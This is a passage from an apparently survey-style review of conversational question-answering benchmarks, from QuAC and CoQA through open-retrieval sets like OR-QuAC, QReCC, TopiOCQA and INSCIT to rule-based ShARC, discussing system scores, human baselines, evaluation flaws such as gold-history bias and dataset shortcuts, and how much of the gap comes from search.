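Each system that did better on CoQA also did better on QuAC, but the gain from BiDAF++ to TR-MT was 14.3 points on QuAC, compared with 22.4 on CoQA. Progress on QuAC then slowed. The best score in a mirror of Choi and colleagues' leaderboard is 76.3, which Ant Group's CKT-QA ensemble reached in August 2022. TR-MT had scored 1.9 points less 32 months earlier.

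CKT-QA matched or exceeded the human F1 on 73.6% of questions, but did so on every question in only 17.9% of dialogues. If its failures were random, it would do so on every question in a seven-question dialogue about 12% of the time. The actual rate is higher, which suggests that failures cluster in certain dialogues, though variation in dialogue length would also raise it.

One obstacle on QuAC is the length of the input. Models like BERT process at most 512 tokens at a time, while a QuAC section and its conversation history average 707 tokens in the development set. The usual solution is to cut the section into overlapping chunks, get an answer from each, and keep the answer with the highest score. But the model never processes the whole section at once, and scores from separate chunks are not comparable.

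*RoR* ("read-over-read"; Zhao, Bao and colleagues, 2021) added a second reading. A first model proposes up to five answers for each chunk. A program merges overlapping proposals and joins the results into a condensed text of at most 184 tokens on QuAC. A second model reads this text in one pass and proposes more answers. The system then measures how many words each candidate shares with the others, on the theory that an answer resembling many others is more likely to be right. It ranks the candidates by giving equal weight to this measure and the models' original scores.

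On QuAC's development questions, RoR's first model alone scored 73.8 and the full system scored 75.7. The full system matched people throughout 17.8% of dialogues, compared with 14.3% for the first model alone. About 0.3 points of the gain in score came from training the model on other question sets first. CoQA helped much more than SQuAD did, after the researchers replaced CoQA's very short answers with whole sentences from the passage. RoR scored 74.9 on the test set and led the leaderboard in May 2021.

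Length probably explains only a small part of QuAC's difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also tested Longformer, which can read 4,096 tokens at once, so it never has to split a QuAC section. It scored 74.3, half a point more than the model that read in chunks.

### Without the correct answers

Both leaderboards give models the gold history, meaning the original answers to earlier questions. The comparison with people is fair because the extra annotators also saw those answers as they went along. But a system in real use has only its own earlier answers, which can be wrong.

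In *Do not let the history haunt you* (2020), Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues tested a single SDNet model on CoQA, replacing the gold answers in the conversation history with the model's own. Its F1 on the development questions fell from 76.0 to 71.6, with declines on all five kinds of text.

In a story about a girl and her dog in the woods, one wrong answer leads to another. After asking how the girl felt, the questioner asks "How about the dog?", and the system wrongly answers "little". The next question is "How did he feel?" When the history contains the gold answers, the system correctly says that he "was acting very interested". When it contains the system's own answer, the system says that he "was thinking of turning back", which describes the girl.

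Mandya and colleagues addressed this by mixing the system's own answers into the history during training. In an experiment on children's stories, this raised F1 from 54.1 to 59.1 when the system had to use its own answers. With gold history, it had scored 61.6.

On QuAC the drop was larger. In *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering*, Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci (2021) studied BERT-HAE, a version of BERT that marks which words of the passage belonged to earlier answers. It scored 63.4 with gold history but 53.5 with its own answers as history, below the 54.8 of a plain BERT that saw only the current question.

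The researchers suspected that BERT-HAE was using the marks to rule out words from earlier answers. Ruling them out works on QuAC because its answers rarely overlap, and after six turns the earlier answers can cover almost half the passage. To test this, they marked the correct answer to the current question as an earlier answer, and BERT-HAE's score fell to 41.7. Simply barring plain BERT from reusing earlier answers raised its score to 56.9.

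That casts doubt on how much systems had learned about conversation. Huang and colleagues had found that marking the previous gold answer improved FlowQA by 5.2 points on QuAC but only 1.2 on CoQA. They suggested that QuAC's open questions have many valid answers, so a system needs to know which one the teacher chose. They may be right, but part of the gain could also come from ruling out the marked answer when choosing the next one.

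Training on a mixture of gold and predicted answers again helped. The best model trained this way scored 58.1 with its own answers as history. A simpler model that saw the earlier questions but not the answers did equally well, at 58.3.

*On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) extended the criticism to other changes in conditions, including smaller training sets and different subject areas. It reported that methods could perform very differently across settings and that high benchmark scores did not necessarily carry over.

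### People question the systems

Replacing the history still leaves the questions fixed. Li and colleagues instead had people talk to four systems about 100 passages from QuAC's development set. All four were built on BERT:

- **BERT** reads the previous two turns along with the question.
- **GraphFlow** adds a network that models how the question, the history and the passage relate.
- **HAM** learns which earlier turns matter most for the current question.
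- **ExCorD**, from *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency*, trains on the original questions and on versions rewritten to make sense alone.

A crowdworker who could not see the passage asked between 8 and 12 questions, then read the passage and marked the answers. These marks were unreliable because workers tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking, and to accept any date as the answer to a "when" question. Li and colleagues therefore had two more people check each answer and took the majority judgment. They collected 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions. Agreement between the checkers was moderate, at 0.598 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

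| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Own answers as history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Own answers, with rewritten questions (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Human judgement (% correct) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Human judgement, answerable questions only (% correct) | 75.9 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 85.3 |

The human ranking differed from the gold-history ranking in two ways. GraphFlow scored higher than BERT with gold history but lower in conversation, and ExCorD's 2.3-point lead over HAM nearly disappeared.

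The reversal between GraphFlow and BERT is less serious than it looks, because people asked BERT more unanswerable questions. BERT declined to answer 42.3% of the questions it was asked, compared with 14.7% for GraphFlow. A questioner who gets few answers has little to follow up on and tends to ask vague questions or ones the passage cannot answer. As a result, 34.6% of the questions put to BERT were unanswerable, compared with 20.6% for GraphFlow. BERT correctly declined 95.2% of its unanswerable questions.

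If each system kept its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, but 20.2% of the questions were unanswerable, as in the original QuAC, GraphFlow would score about 81.0 and BERT about 79.8. That is the same order as with gold history. BERT's lead in live conversation therefore came from the easier mix of questions it received. Using BERT did lead to that mix, but this is weak evidence that BERT is the better system.

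### Repairing the questions

Live conversations are expensive, so Li and colleagues looked for an automatic test that would agree better with human judges. Giving systems their own earlier answers as history, as Mandya and Siblini and their colleagues had done, ranked all four systems in nearly the same order as the judges did. GraphFlow's score fell the most, by 15.3 points, and ExCorD's fell the least, by 6.5.

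But a question written to follow one answer may not make sense after another. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that its own answers made 23% of the questions invalid. The invalid questions were of three kinds:

- **A reference has nothing to refer to (44.0%).** Someone asks for the band Frenzal Rhomb's first song. The human answer is "Punch in the Face", but the system declines to answer. The next question, "How did it fare?", then makes no sense.
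- **The question does not fit the conversation (39.1%).** One question mentions Billy Graham's mumps diagnosis, which the system's previous answer had left out.
- **The correct answer changes (16.9%).** A question about "this change in crew" follows an answer about one musician rejoining a band. If the system instead mentions another musician leaving, the question is about a different event.

In 37.0% of the cases with a missing reference, the system had given a different but correct answer to an open question.

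The proposed remedy deals with missing references. A program for working out what words such as "it" refer to is run on each question twice, once with the gold history and once with the system's own answers. If the results differ, the program replaces the word with the name from the gold history, so that "How did it fare?" would become "How did Punch in the Face fare?" In a check of 100 conversations, 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid, and it flagged 72% of the invalid questions. Its rewrites were correct 68% of the time. One incorrect rewrite changed "Did they arrest him for doing this?" to "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

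Li and colleagues also tried replacing invalid questions with standalone versions that people had written. The resulting scores usually agreed with the human judges less well than scores from automatic rewriting did. The human versions were longer and added details that confused the systems.

Rewriting changed no system's F1 by more than 1.4 points and did not change the ranking obtained with the systems' own answers. Li and colleagues also measured, for pairs of systems, how often each test gave the same winner on a passage as the human judges did. The test with rewriting matched the judges most often for most pairs, but no automatic test reached 70% for any pair.

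## 2019 to 2022: the answer must first be found in a large collection

Li and colleagues repaired broken questions on QuAC by replacing words such as "it" with the names they stood for. A system without a passage needs that repair far more often, because it has to search for the answer and "it" doesn't identify what to search for. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers built several benchmarks in which systems are not given the passage and must search millions of passages from Wikipedia or the wider web.

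### How a system gets from question to answer

Suppose someone asks who played Harry Potter in the films and gets the answer "Daniel Radcliffe". The next question is "Where was he born?" A system that already has Radcliffe's Wikipedia article can often answer without working out who "he" is, since the article is about one man. Without the article, the usual system works in three stages:

1. **Rewriting.** A rewriter turns the question into one that makes sense alone: "Where was Daniel Radcliffe born?"
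2. **Retrieval.** A retriever searches the collection with the new question and returns a short ranked list of passages.
3. **Reading.** A reader copies or writes an answer from those passages: "London".

A traditional retriever such as BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The only useful word in "Where was he born?" is "born", which appears in most biographies.

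| Question sent to the retriever | What the search finds | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was he born? | Biographies of many people | A stranger's birthplace, or none |
| Where was Harry Potter born? | Pages about the fictional wizard | A detail from the novels |
| Where was Daniel Radcliffe born? | Radcliffe's article | London |

In the second row, the rewriter has chosen the wrong name. The search and the reader then work correctly on the rewritten question, but the answer is wrong. Gold history would stop the error from spreading to the next turn, but not to later stages of the same turn.

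Because the final score doesn't show which stage of a system failed, researchers replace one stage's output with a human-made version and measure how much the score rises.

Some systems skip the rewriter and give the conversation history to a dense retriever. This is a model that represents the question as one list of numbers (q) and each passage as another (p), then ranks passages by

score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

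Training adjusts the model so that a question scores highest with its correct passage. The two can then match without sharing any words.

### Rewriting the follow-up questions

*Can You Unpack That?* (Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber, 2019) introduced CANARD, the first large set of conversational questions rewritten to make sense on their own. Crowdworkers rewrote 40,527 questions from QuAC. They saw one question at a time and were told to change as little as possible.

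| Original question | Rewritten question | Source of the missing words |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in 1983? | What happened to Anna Vissi in 1983? | The article's title |
| Did they have any children? | Did Anna Vissi and Nikos Karvelas have any children together? | The first answer |
| Did she have any other children? | Did Anna Vissi have any other children than her daughter Sofia? | The second answer |

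When the researchers replaced the first pronoun in each question with the article's title, only about a third of the results closely resembled the human rewrites, so swapping pronouns for names is not enough.

CANARD has no collection to search, and it scores question rewrites rather than answers. It uses BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a rewrite shares with a person's version. Unchanged questions scored 36.3, questions with their pronouns replaced scored 47.4, and a trained model's rewrites scored 49.7. One person's rewrites scored 59.9 against another's.

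Some of the trained model's mistakes would make a search fail. The question "Did she have any more works than those 3?" refers to the writer Giannina Braschi and three of her books. The model produced "Did La Comedia have any more works than La Comedia 3?", which replaces the author with one of her books. Another rewrite, "How many games did Ozzie Smith win?", is fluent but wrong, because the question was about his team, the Cardinals.

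The Conversational Assistance Track (CAsT) began in 2019 as part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared evaluations of search systems. Its first edition had 80 dialogues with 748 questions, and systems had to rank 38.4 million passages by relevance to each question. Because systems returned a ranking, not an answer, CAsT has no human F1 score to compare with the other benchmarks.

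Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting*, pointed out that CAsT's 80 dialogues are far too few to train a model and that the dataset came without answer texts. Its official test set has relevance judgements for only 173 questions from 20 dialogues, according to *Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (2020). That study trained its rewriter on CANARD and tested it on CAsT.

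### Searching with QuAC's questions

In *Open-Retrieval Conversational Question Answering*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined existing data into OR-QuAC, which adds a collection to search to QuAC's questions and answers. CAsT already had a collection but no answers. OR-QuAC contains the 5,644 QuAC dialogues that CANARD covers, with the same 40,527 questions, and over 11 million passages from all of English Wikipedia.

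QuAC's students knew their topic before they began, so many first questions don't name it. One dialogue about the Chinese scientist Zhang Heng opens by asking what "he" had to do with science and technology. The researchers therefore had to replace each first question with CANARD's version, which names the subject. They left the later questions unchanged.

Their system has a dense retriever, which reads the current question, the conversation's first question and up to six recent ones. It does not see the earlier answers. The retriever passes five passages to a BERT model that does two jobs. As a reranker, it scores each passage again by reading it together with the question, and as a reader, it proposes a span from each passage. The system adds the three scores and returns the span with the highest total:

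total = retriever score + reranker score + reader score

The system scored 29.4 on the test questions. It scored 26.3 when given only the first of the earlier questions, and 24.7 when a keyword search replaced the dense retriever. It matched or exceeded the human F1 on 24.1% of questions, and on every question in only 0.6% of dialogues.

The retriever found only 31% of the correct passages, which explains much of the low score. A program that declines every question would score 22.5 on QuAC, and the system probably did only a little better than that.

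OR-QuAC is also narrower than the size of its collection suggests, because all the answers in a dialogue come from one section of one article, as Qu and colleagues acknowledged. A system that finds the right article on the first turn could in principle answer the later questions from it without searching the collection again.

Apple built QReCC to try to loosen that restriction. Anantha and colleagues took question sequences from QuAC and CAsT, and had annotators write new follow-ups to questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The dataset has 13,598 conversations with 79,952 questions. Annotators rewrote each question so that it made sense without the rest of the conversation, typed it into a web search engine and wrote an answer from what they found. One annotator wrote the rewrites, the answers and any new questions for a whole conversation, so annotators weren't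 asking anyone else for information.

The researchers collected the roughly 14,000 web pages that the annotators had used and added 9.9 million random ones as distractors. They split the pages into 54 million passages. Only 9% of the questions made sense without rewriting.

The baseline system rewrote questions with a model called Transformer++, retrieved passages with BM25 and read them with BERT. The researchers ran it with three versions of the questions. They also ran the reader with the correct passage supplied, so no search was needed.

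| Version of the question | Relevant passage in top 10 | F1 after searching | F1 with correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1% | 9.1 | 17.2 |
| Rewritten by the model | 26.5% | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| Rewritten by people | 32.8% | 21.8 | 36.4 |

The search almost always failed when it used the original wording of follow-up questions like "Where was he born?" Rewriting the questions by machine more than quadrupled the search's success rate and doubled the final F1. Rewriting also nearly doubled the score when the correct passage was supplied, so unclear questions hurt reading as well as retrieval. But the reading model had been trained on human rewrites, and one trained on the original follow-ups might have done better with them.

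The search scores may be too low, because a program marked a passage as relevant if part of it had an F1 of at least 80 against the annotator's answer, and nobody checked whether other passages also answered the question.

Anantha and colleagues compared their score of 19.1 on QReCC with a "human upper bound" of 75.45. To calculate this bound, they searched with the human rewrites of the questions and had a program pick, from the top 100 passages, the span that best matched the reference answer. The bound is therefore the highest score a span-copying system could have reached with those search results, not a score achieved by people. They did not report how closely one person's answers match another's.

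The study also cast doubt on BLEU, the measure used for CANARD. Annotators judged 10,000 machine rewrites as correct or incorrect, and BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.58 with their judgements. Comparing the top ten Google results for the machine and human rewrites gave a correlation of 0.80. Search is the better test because a rewrite can use different words and still find the right pages.

### Conversations that change topic

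*TopiOCQA* (Adlakha, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2021) includes conversations that move from one subject to another, as people often do when looking things up. It paired a questioner with an answerer who could read Wikipedia and click its links. The questioner saw only the titles and section headings of articles that the answerer had visited or that the last answer's evidence linked to. For example, if the evidence came from Daniel Radcliffe's article and included a link to London, the questioner could ask about London next.

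The dataset has 3,920 conversations and 50,466 turns, with an average of 13 turns and four articles per conversation. Most conversations begin with a real Google query from Natural Questions. The answerer highlighted a span as evidence and then wrote a free-form answer. On 28% of turns, the answer is in a different article from the previous answer. Questioners usually asked roughly three questions on an article before moving on, and they often returned to an earlier article later in the conversation.

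One conversation starts with the Byzantine Empire. An answer mentions Sultan Mehmed's army, and the next question is "did he conquer other territories as well?" The conversation then moves to Anatolia, Turkey and Ankara. The ninth question asks whether any of "these cities" had links to "the first empire you were discussing". Understanding it requires the first question and the answers to the seventh and eighth.

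Systems searched 5.9 million Wikipedia articles. *History-Aware Conversational Dense Retrieval* (2024) gives the size of this collection as 25 million passages. The best system used Fusion-in-Decoder, a model that reads many retrieved passages together and writes one answer. Trained on questions with their full conversation history, it scored 55.8, 14.2 points below the human score of 70.0. GPT-3, which was not trained on the benchmark and had no text to read, scored 38.2 points below the human score.

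The extra annotators who produced the human score had the earlier answers and a list of the articles used so far, so they had a good idea where to look. The system searched all of Wikipedia, so the 14.2-point gap is not between equivalent searches.

### Searching many documents and combining several

A benchmark can require a system to search millions of documents even if each answer comes from a single sentence. Searching a large collection mainly tests whether the system can find the right text. Combining several documents in one answer also tests whether the system recognises that one source is not enough and can put the pieces together correctly. Descriptions of "multi-document" benchmarks often do not distinguish between these two tasks.

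| Benchmark | Sources used across a conversation | Evidence for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| OR-QuAC | One section of one article | One span |
| QReCC | Often the same passage, sometimes several web pages | One web page, sometimes several parts of it |
| TopiOCQA | Four articles on average | One span |
| INSCIT | Any Wikipedia articles | Up to four passages |

Neither CANARD nor CAsT requires an answer that combines information from several passages, because CANARD involves no search and the task in CAsT is to rank passages. QReCC comes closest among the older sets, because some annotators summarised several passages, but these came from the same page. TopiOCQA's conversations cover several articles, but each answer comes from only one. According to the comparison in INSCIT, MultiDoc2Dial, a benchmark of conversations about public services, does not require several pieces of evidence for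 one answer either.

*INSCIT* (Wu, Parish and colleagues, 2022) requires systems to search Wikipedia before replying. It contains 805 conversations with 4,712 turns. One worker asked a question after reading the opening of a Wikipedia article, and two others independently searched Wikipedia, chose up to four passages each and replied. Another worker checked the replies and picked the more comprehensive one to continue the conversation.

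The answerers could reply in four ways:

- **A direct answer** (71.5% of turns).
- **A partial answer** (13.1%). Asked whether *The Matrix* was an adaptation, one answerer said that it was not explicitly adapted but drew heavily on another writer's work.
- **A clarifying question** (12.7%). Asked about PepsiCo's major competitor, one answerer asked whether the questioner meant drinks or snacks.
- **No information** (2.7%).

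In INSCIT, 30% of direct and partial answers draw on more than one passage, and these make up about a quarter of all turns. Clarifying questions draw on 2.8 passages on average, usually because the search has found too many possible answers. These figures are high partly because workers earned a bonus for using several passages. Each passage is a single paragraph, so some answers that combine passages may draw on one article rather than several documents.

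The best system used a dense retriever first trained on TopiOCQA, a second model that chose up to four of the retrieved passages, and a third that wrote the reply. The system's replies scored 27.8 on word-overlap F1, compared with 43.5 for people. Its choice of passages scored an F1 of 23.7, compared with 52.5 for people.

The two workers also chose different kinds of reply for 23% of the questions where their answers were equally comprehensive. On the PepsiCo question, the second worker named Coca-Cola for drinks and Kraft Foods for snacks, which is at least as helpful as asking for clarification. An F1 score would penalise a system for choosing a different kind of reply from the reference.

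On a scale of 1 to 5, human judges rated the system's replies 4.74 for agreement with the passages it had chosen, almost the same as people's replies (4.77). For coherence with the conversation, the system scored 3.77 and people scored 4.85. The system usually reported its sources accurately but often chose the wrong ones.

The system still made mistakes when the researchers gave it the passages that people had chosen. They examined 20 cases with several passages, and most of the replies left out some of the passages or added incorrect facts. People had asked a clarifying question in nine of the 20 cases, and the system did so in one.

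### How much of the gap comes from search

The table compares these results with the best score on QuAC, where the system already has the text. QReCC is missing because it has no human score.

| Benchmark | System | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, August 2022 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 4.8 |
| OR-QuAC, 2020 | 29.4 | 81.1 (from QuAC) | 51.7 |
| TopiOCQA, 2021 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 14.2 |
| INSCIT, 2022 | 27.8 | 43.5 | 15.7 |

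The comparison overstates the difficulty of search, because QuAC's figure follows four years of competition and the others are first attempts. A fairer comparison for OR-QuAC is the BERT system that used two earlier turns, because both systems read with BERT. That system scored 16.2 points below people on QuAC, which suggests that search accounts for about 35 points of OR-QuAC's 52-point gap. This estimate is rough, because the test questions are not identical and the systems differ in other ways.

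On INSCIT, using the passages that people had chosen raised the score from 27.8 to 37.4, which closes about 60% of the 15.7-point gap. The remaining 6.1 points reflect how well the system wrote its replies, including when it chose to ask for clarification.

Search mattered less on QReCC. With machine-rewritten questions, supplying the correct passage added 13.2 points, and also using human rewrites added another 4.1. The score was then 36.4, still 39 points below the 75.45 that the best possible spans would score, so most of the shortfall came from the reader. Part of the problem was that the reader could only copy text from the passage, while annotators had often paraphrased or summarised.

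Search accounts for most of the gap on OR-QuAC and INSCIT, but less than half of it on QReCC. The second cause is easy to overlook because QReCC's huge collection seems to explain its very low end-to-end score.

### Where these benchmarks stand in 2026

Search on TopiOCQA has improved, though there is still room for improvement. Researchers often measure it by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives 100 points if the correct passage comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on, then averages over all questions. *CompCQR* (2026) introduced a method in which a language model writes the search queries without further training. The method scored 42.3 on TopiOCQA, compared with 38.0 for the best earlier method in its comparison and the 50 that a system would get by always ranking the correct passage second.

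Changes of topic may no longer be the main obstacle. *CompCQR* compared its method's results on turns that changed topic with those on turns that did not. The method did slightly better on the changes of topic with GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and slightly worse on them with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) uses TopiOCQA to test directly how well a model handles changes of topic. The model must label each message as a new topic or a continuation and pick out the earlier messages that matter.

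Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, tested several kinds of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from retrieved texts. They ran Llama 3 8B zero-shot on eight benchmarks. The table shows the model's F1 score with no retrieved text, with the best search method for each benchmark, and with the correct passage.

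| Benchmark | No text | Best search | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, with search added | 19.0 | 29.2 | 38.0 |
| QReCC | 35.9 | 42.2 | 54.1 |
| TopiOCQA | 34.2 | 43.5 | 59.0 |
| INSCIT | 20.5 | 25.9 | 37.2 |

On QReCC, TopiOCQA and INSCIT, the best search method improved scores only about a third as much as the correct passage did, and on QuAC just over half as much. The collections searched were much smaller than those in the original benchmarks, which should have made the search easier. TopiOCQA's, for example, had about 169,000 passages instead of 25 million. These zero-shot scores are not comparable with those of the trained systems of 2020 to 2022.

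The best search method on all three was HyDE, in which the language model writes a made-up answer and then searches for passages that resemble it. On TopiOCQA, it raised MRR (counting only the top five passages) from 8.7 to 25.1, probably because a made-up answer names the subject, as a rewritten question would. "Daniel Radcliffe was born in Manchester" is false, but it would still lead a search to Radcliffe's article.

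Explicit question rewriting scored 26.9 on TopiOCQA in the same experiment, lower than using no text at all. This seems to contradict the evidence from QReCC, but the rewriting evidently made almost no difference to the search, since its MRR was within 0.2 points of the plain method's on all eight benchmarks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether good rewrites help a system find the right passage.

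## 2018 to 2022: conversations about rules, public services and household tasks

The answer to a question in CoQA or QuAC is the same whoever asks it, but the answer to "Do I qualify for maternity leave?" depends on the person's job and what she has told her employer. A system that has only the rule needs those facts before it can answer, so it may have to ask for them.

ShARC (Shaping Answers with Rules through Conversation), a dataset of conversations about rules, appeared in September 2018, one month after CoQA and QuAC, although its leaderboard lists its first two systems under May 2018. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers released similar datasets about public services, customer service, troubleshooting and household tasks. All of these datasets predate ChatGPT. InsCoQA, which challenges large language models with procedural questions, came six years after ShARC.

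### ShARC: answer the question or ask for a fact

In *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018) gave systems four inputs: a short rule, a user's question, the follow-up questions the user has already answered, and a scenario (the user's description of their own situation, which may be empty). The system must respond with "yes", "no", "irrelevant" (if the rule has nothing to do with the question) or a follow-up question.

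In one example, a user who works for an employer in Canada asks whether to keep paying National Insurance, the British social security contribution. Under the rule, people working outside the European Economic Area must pay for the first 52 weeks. Applying it requires knowing that Canada is outside the area, which the rule does not mention. The user also hasn't said how long the job has lasted, so the system has to ask, "Have you been working abroad 52 weeks or less?"

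After the first question, ShARC reverses the roles in CoQA and QuAC, so the system asks the questions and the user answers "yes" or "no".

### A rule with two conditions

Another of ShARC's rules lists two conditions for Statutory Maternity Leave in Britain. The person must be an employee rather than a "worker" (a separate legal category), and must give her employer the correct notice. These conditions are bullet points with no "and" or "or" between them, so the reader needs general knowledge to see that both are necessary. Saeidi and colleagues found this kind of gap in 13 of 100 sampled rules.

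A simple logic with three values, which Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, applied to ShARC, makes the decision explicit. Each condition is true, false or "maybe", where "maybe" means that the user has not yet supplied the fact. The values have an order, false < maybe < true, and two operations combine them:

A and B = the lower of the two values

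A or B = the higher of the two values

The answer is "yes" if the result is true and "no" if it is false. If the result is "maybe", the system must ask about a condition that is still open. The table applies this to the maternity rule and shows what would happen if a reader mistook it for an "or" rule.

| Is she an employee? | Has she given notice? | Correct response (both needed) | Response if either were enough |
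|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Unknown | Ask about her job | Ask about her job |
| Yes | Unknown | Ask about notice | Yes |
| No | Unknown | No | Ask about notice |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |

If the user mentions in her scenario that she is an employee, the system can skip the first question and start on the second row. If she then replies that she has not given notice, the system reaches the last row and answers "no". A system that misread the rule would have answered "yes" without asking her anything.

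### How the researchers built ShARC

Saeidi and colleagues took 948 rules from government and other official-information websites, including Britain's gov.uk and the US tax authority's site. Expert annotators wrote one question for each rule, deliberately leaving out the facts needed to answer it. The rest of the work went to crowdworkers:

1. A worker plays the assistant and writes follow-up questions. The "user" is a program that replies "yes" or "no" at random.
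2. Other workers continue the conversation from the replies that the program did not give, until the rule has a complete tree of possible conversations.
3. Another worker sees some of the questions and replies, and writes a scenario that fits them. For example, "Are you working or preparing for work?" with the reply "No" became a story about someone who had been laid off and was not able to look for a job yet.

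The researchers simulated the user with a program because they expected people to say "yes" too often or to focus on a rule's first condition. They also created irrelevant questions by pairing rules with questions from other documents, such as a rule about motorcycle helmets with a question about Working Tax Credit.

The resulting dataset has 32,436 items, each a point in a conversation where the system must respond. That is about 34 items per rule, so it is less varied than you would expect from its size. The test set covers 251 rules.

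Systems get two accuracy scores for choosing among the four kinds of response. Micro accuracy is the percentage of all items for which the system chooses correctly. Macro accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the four kinds, so rare kinds count as much as common ones. BLEU is used to score the wording of follow-up questions.

The best of the first systems, a pipeline of separate programs, reached 61.9% micro and 68.9% macro accuracy. A neural network trained to do the whole task reached 44.8% and 42.8%. On examples with no scenario to interpret, even a set of hand-written rules chose the right kind of response 79.1% of the time.

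Scenarios were much harder. Saeidi and colleagues separately tested whether models could determine if a scenario answered a given question with "yes", with "no" or not at all. A simple model based on word counts had the highest micro accuracy, 68.2%, but its macro accuracy was only 33.3%. A program that always replied "not at all" would get the same scores, since 4,003 of the 5,866 test items have that answer. The pipeline used this model to read scenarios, so in effect it ignored them.

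In a sample of 100 scenarios, 51% required an inference that the text did not spell out, such as working out that a man whose girlfriend is having a baby by her ex is not the baby's father. Another 25% stated the needed fact directly.

### Solving ShARC by its patterns

Researchers at IBM soon showed that systems could do well on ShARC without understanding the rules. Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Conversational QA*, found four patterns in the data:

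- When the final answer is "yes" or "no", it matches the user's last reply 74.6% of the time. This happens because one "no" settles an "and" rule and one "yes" settles an "or" rule.
- The more questions the assistant has asked, the less likely it is to ask another.
- The assistant usually asks about conditions in the order in which the rule lists them.
- If there is no scenario and no history, the answer is "irrelevant" in two-thirds of cases.

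They then wrote a short program. If there is no scenario or history and the question shares few words with the rule, the program answers "irrelevant". Otherwise, if the rule has more conditions than the number of questions asked so far, it forms the next question by putting "Are you" in front of the next condition. Otherwise, it repeats the user's last reply as the answer.

On the maternity rule, this program would choose the right kind of response at four of the five points in the conversation. It would ask about the first condition and then the second, answer "yes" after two "yes" replies, and answer "no" after a "yes" and a "no". Its only mistake would come when the user's first reply was "no", because it would still ask about the second condition. Its first question would be the ungrammatical "Are you you're an employee", which would still get a partial BLEU score.

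Verma and colleagues compared the program with three neural models on the development questions. They then shuffled the earlier questions and replies in about 20% of the items. The table gives micro accuracy.

| System | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Three-instruction program | 63.7 | 58.5 |
| BiSon | 66.0 | 61.5 |
| E3 | 67.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-QA | 68.6 | 63.4 |

The best neural model was only 4.9 points ahead of the program, and all three lost four to five points when the order changed. The logic of "and" and "or" does not depend on order, so a system that applied the rule should have scored the same. The test is somewhat artificial, though, because shuffling produces conversations that would never happen, in which the assistant keeps asking questions after a "no" has already settled the answer.

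The researchers also trained the models on a modified dataset with weaker patterns. BERT-QA's accuracy then stayed between 66.0% and 66.5% on the original, shuffled and modified questions. On the original questions, its accuracy fell by only about two points, while BiSon's fell by more than eight. The patterns had therefore probably contributed less to BERT-QA's score than the comparison with the program suggests.

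The BLEU scores had a separate flaw, because the official scoring program counted only the items on which both the reference and the system asked a question. A system could therefore earn a perfect score by asking one correctly worded question and giving a final answer everywhere else. When Verma and colleagues counted the missing questions as failures, BiSon's score fell from 54.1 to 14.3.

### Later scores on ShARC

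The best micro accuracy on the leaderboard rose from 61.9% in May 2018 to 67.6% in February 2019 and 77.4% in January 2021. The 2019 system, described in *E3* (Zhong and Zettlemoyer, 2019), listed the conditions in the rule, checked which of them the conversation had settled, and turned an open one into a question. In May 2023 a system called BiAE reached 77.9%, and the organisers closed the competition in 2024. BiAE scored 80.5% on the development questions, nearly 17 points above the three-instruction program, so patterns as simple as those cannot explain its result.

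These figures have no comparable human score. Saeidi and colleagues reported a human accuracy of 93.9%, but only for choosing whether to answer "yes", answer "no" or ask a follow-up question, with irrelevant questions left out. They treated the majority vote of three people as the correct response. The three probably included the person being scored, which would make the figure too high. All three chose the same response on 72.3% of the items.

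Erwin and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3, a large language model with 70 billion parameters, by giving it 20 worked examples. The model lists a rule's conditions as questions and joins them into a formula, which a program evaluates using the three-valued logic. The system reached 70.2% micro accuracy on the test set, 7.7 points below BiAE. A smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on ShARC data read the scenarios, so the system was not purely few-shot.

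Finding the conditions was harder for Llama than combining them. On 193 rules with human-written formulas, Llama produced an equivalent formula about 92% of the time when it was given the conditions. Llama and the other leading models produced one only 40% to 45% of the time when they also had to find the conditions.

The researchers also examined 160 of the system's errors on the development questions and judged that 36% of the responses could be considered correct. Several items concern a tax exemption for goods sold to charity. The system asked whether the user was selling to an eligible charity. The conversation had not established this, but the reference answers assumed it. If the same share held for all the errors, the system's accuracy on these questions would rise from 79.0% to about 87%. The system's own developers made these judgments, so the true figure may be lower, but some of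 the gap on ShARC clearly depends on how much a careful adviser should assume.

### Doc2Dial: whole web pages and free replies

ShARC's rules are a few sentences long, and its users can reply only "yes" or "no". *doc2dial* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2020) removed both limits. It uses 487 pages, averaging 888 tokens, from American public-service websites on social security, veterans' benefits, driving and student aid, and has 4,793 conversations averaging 14 messages each.

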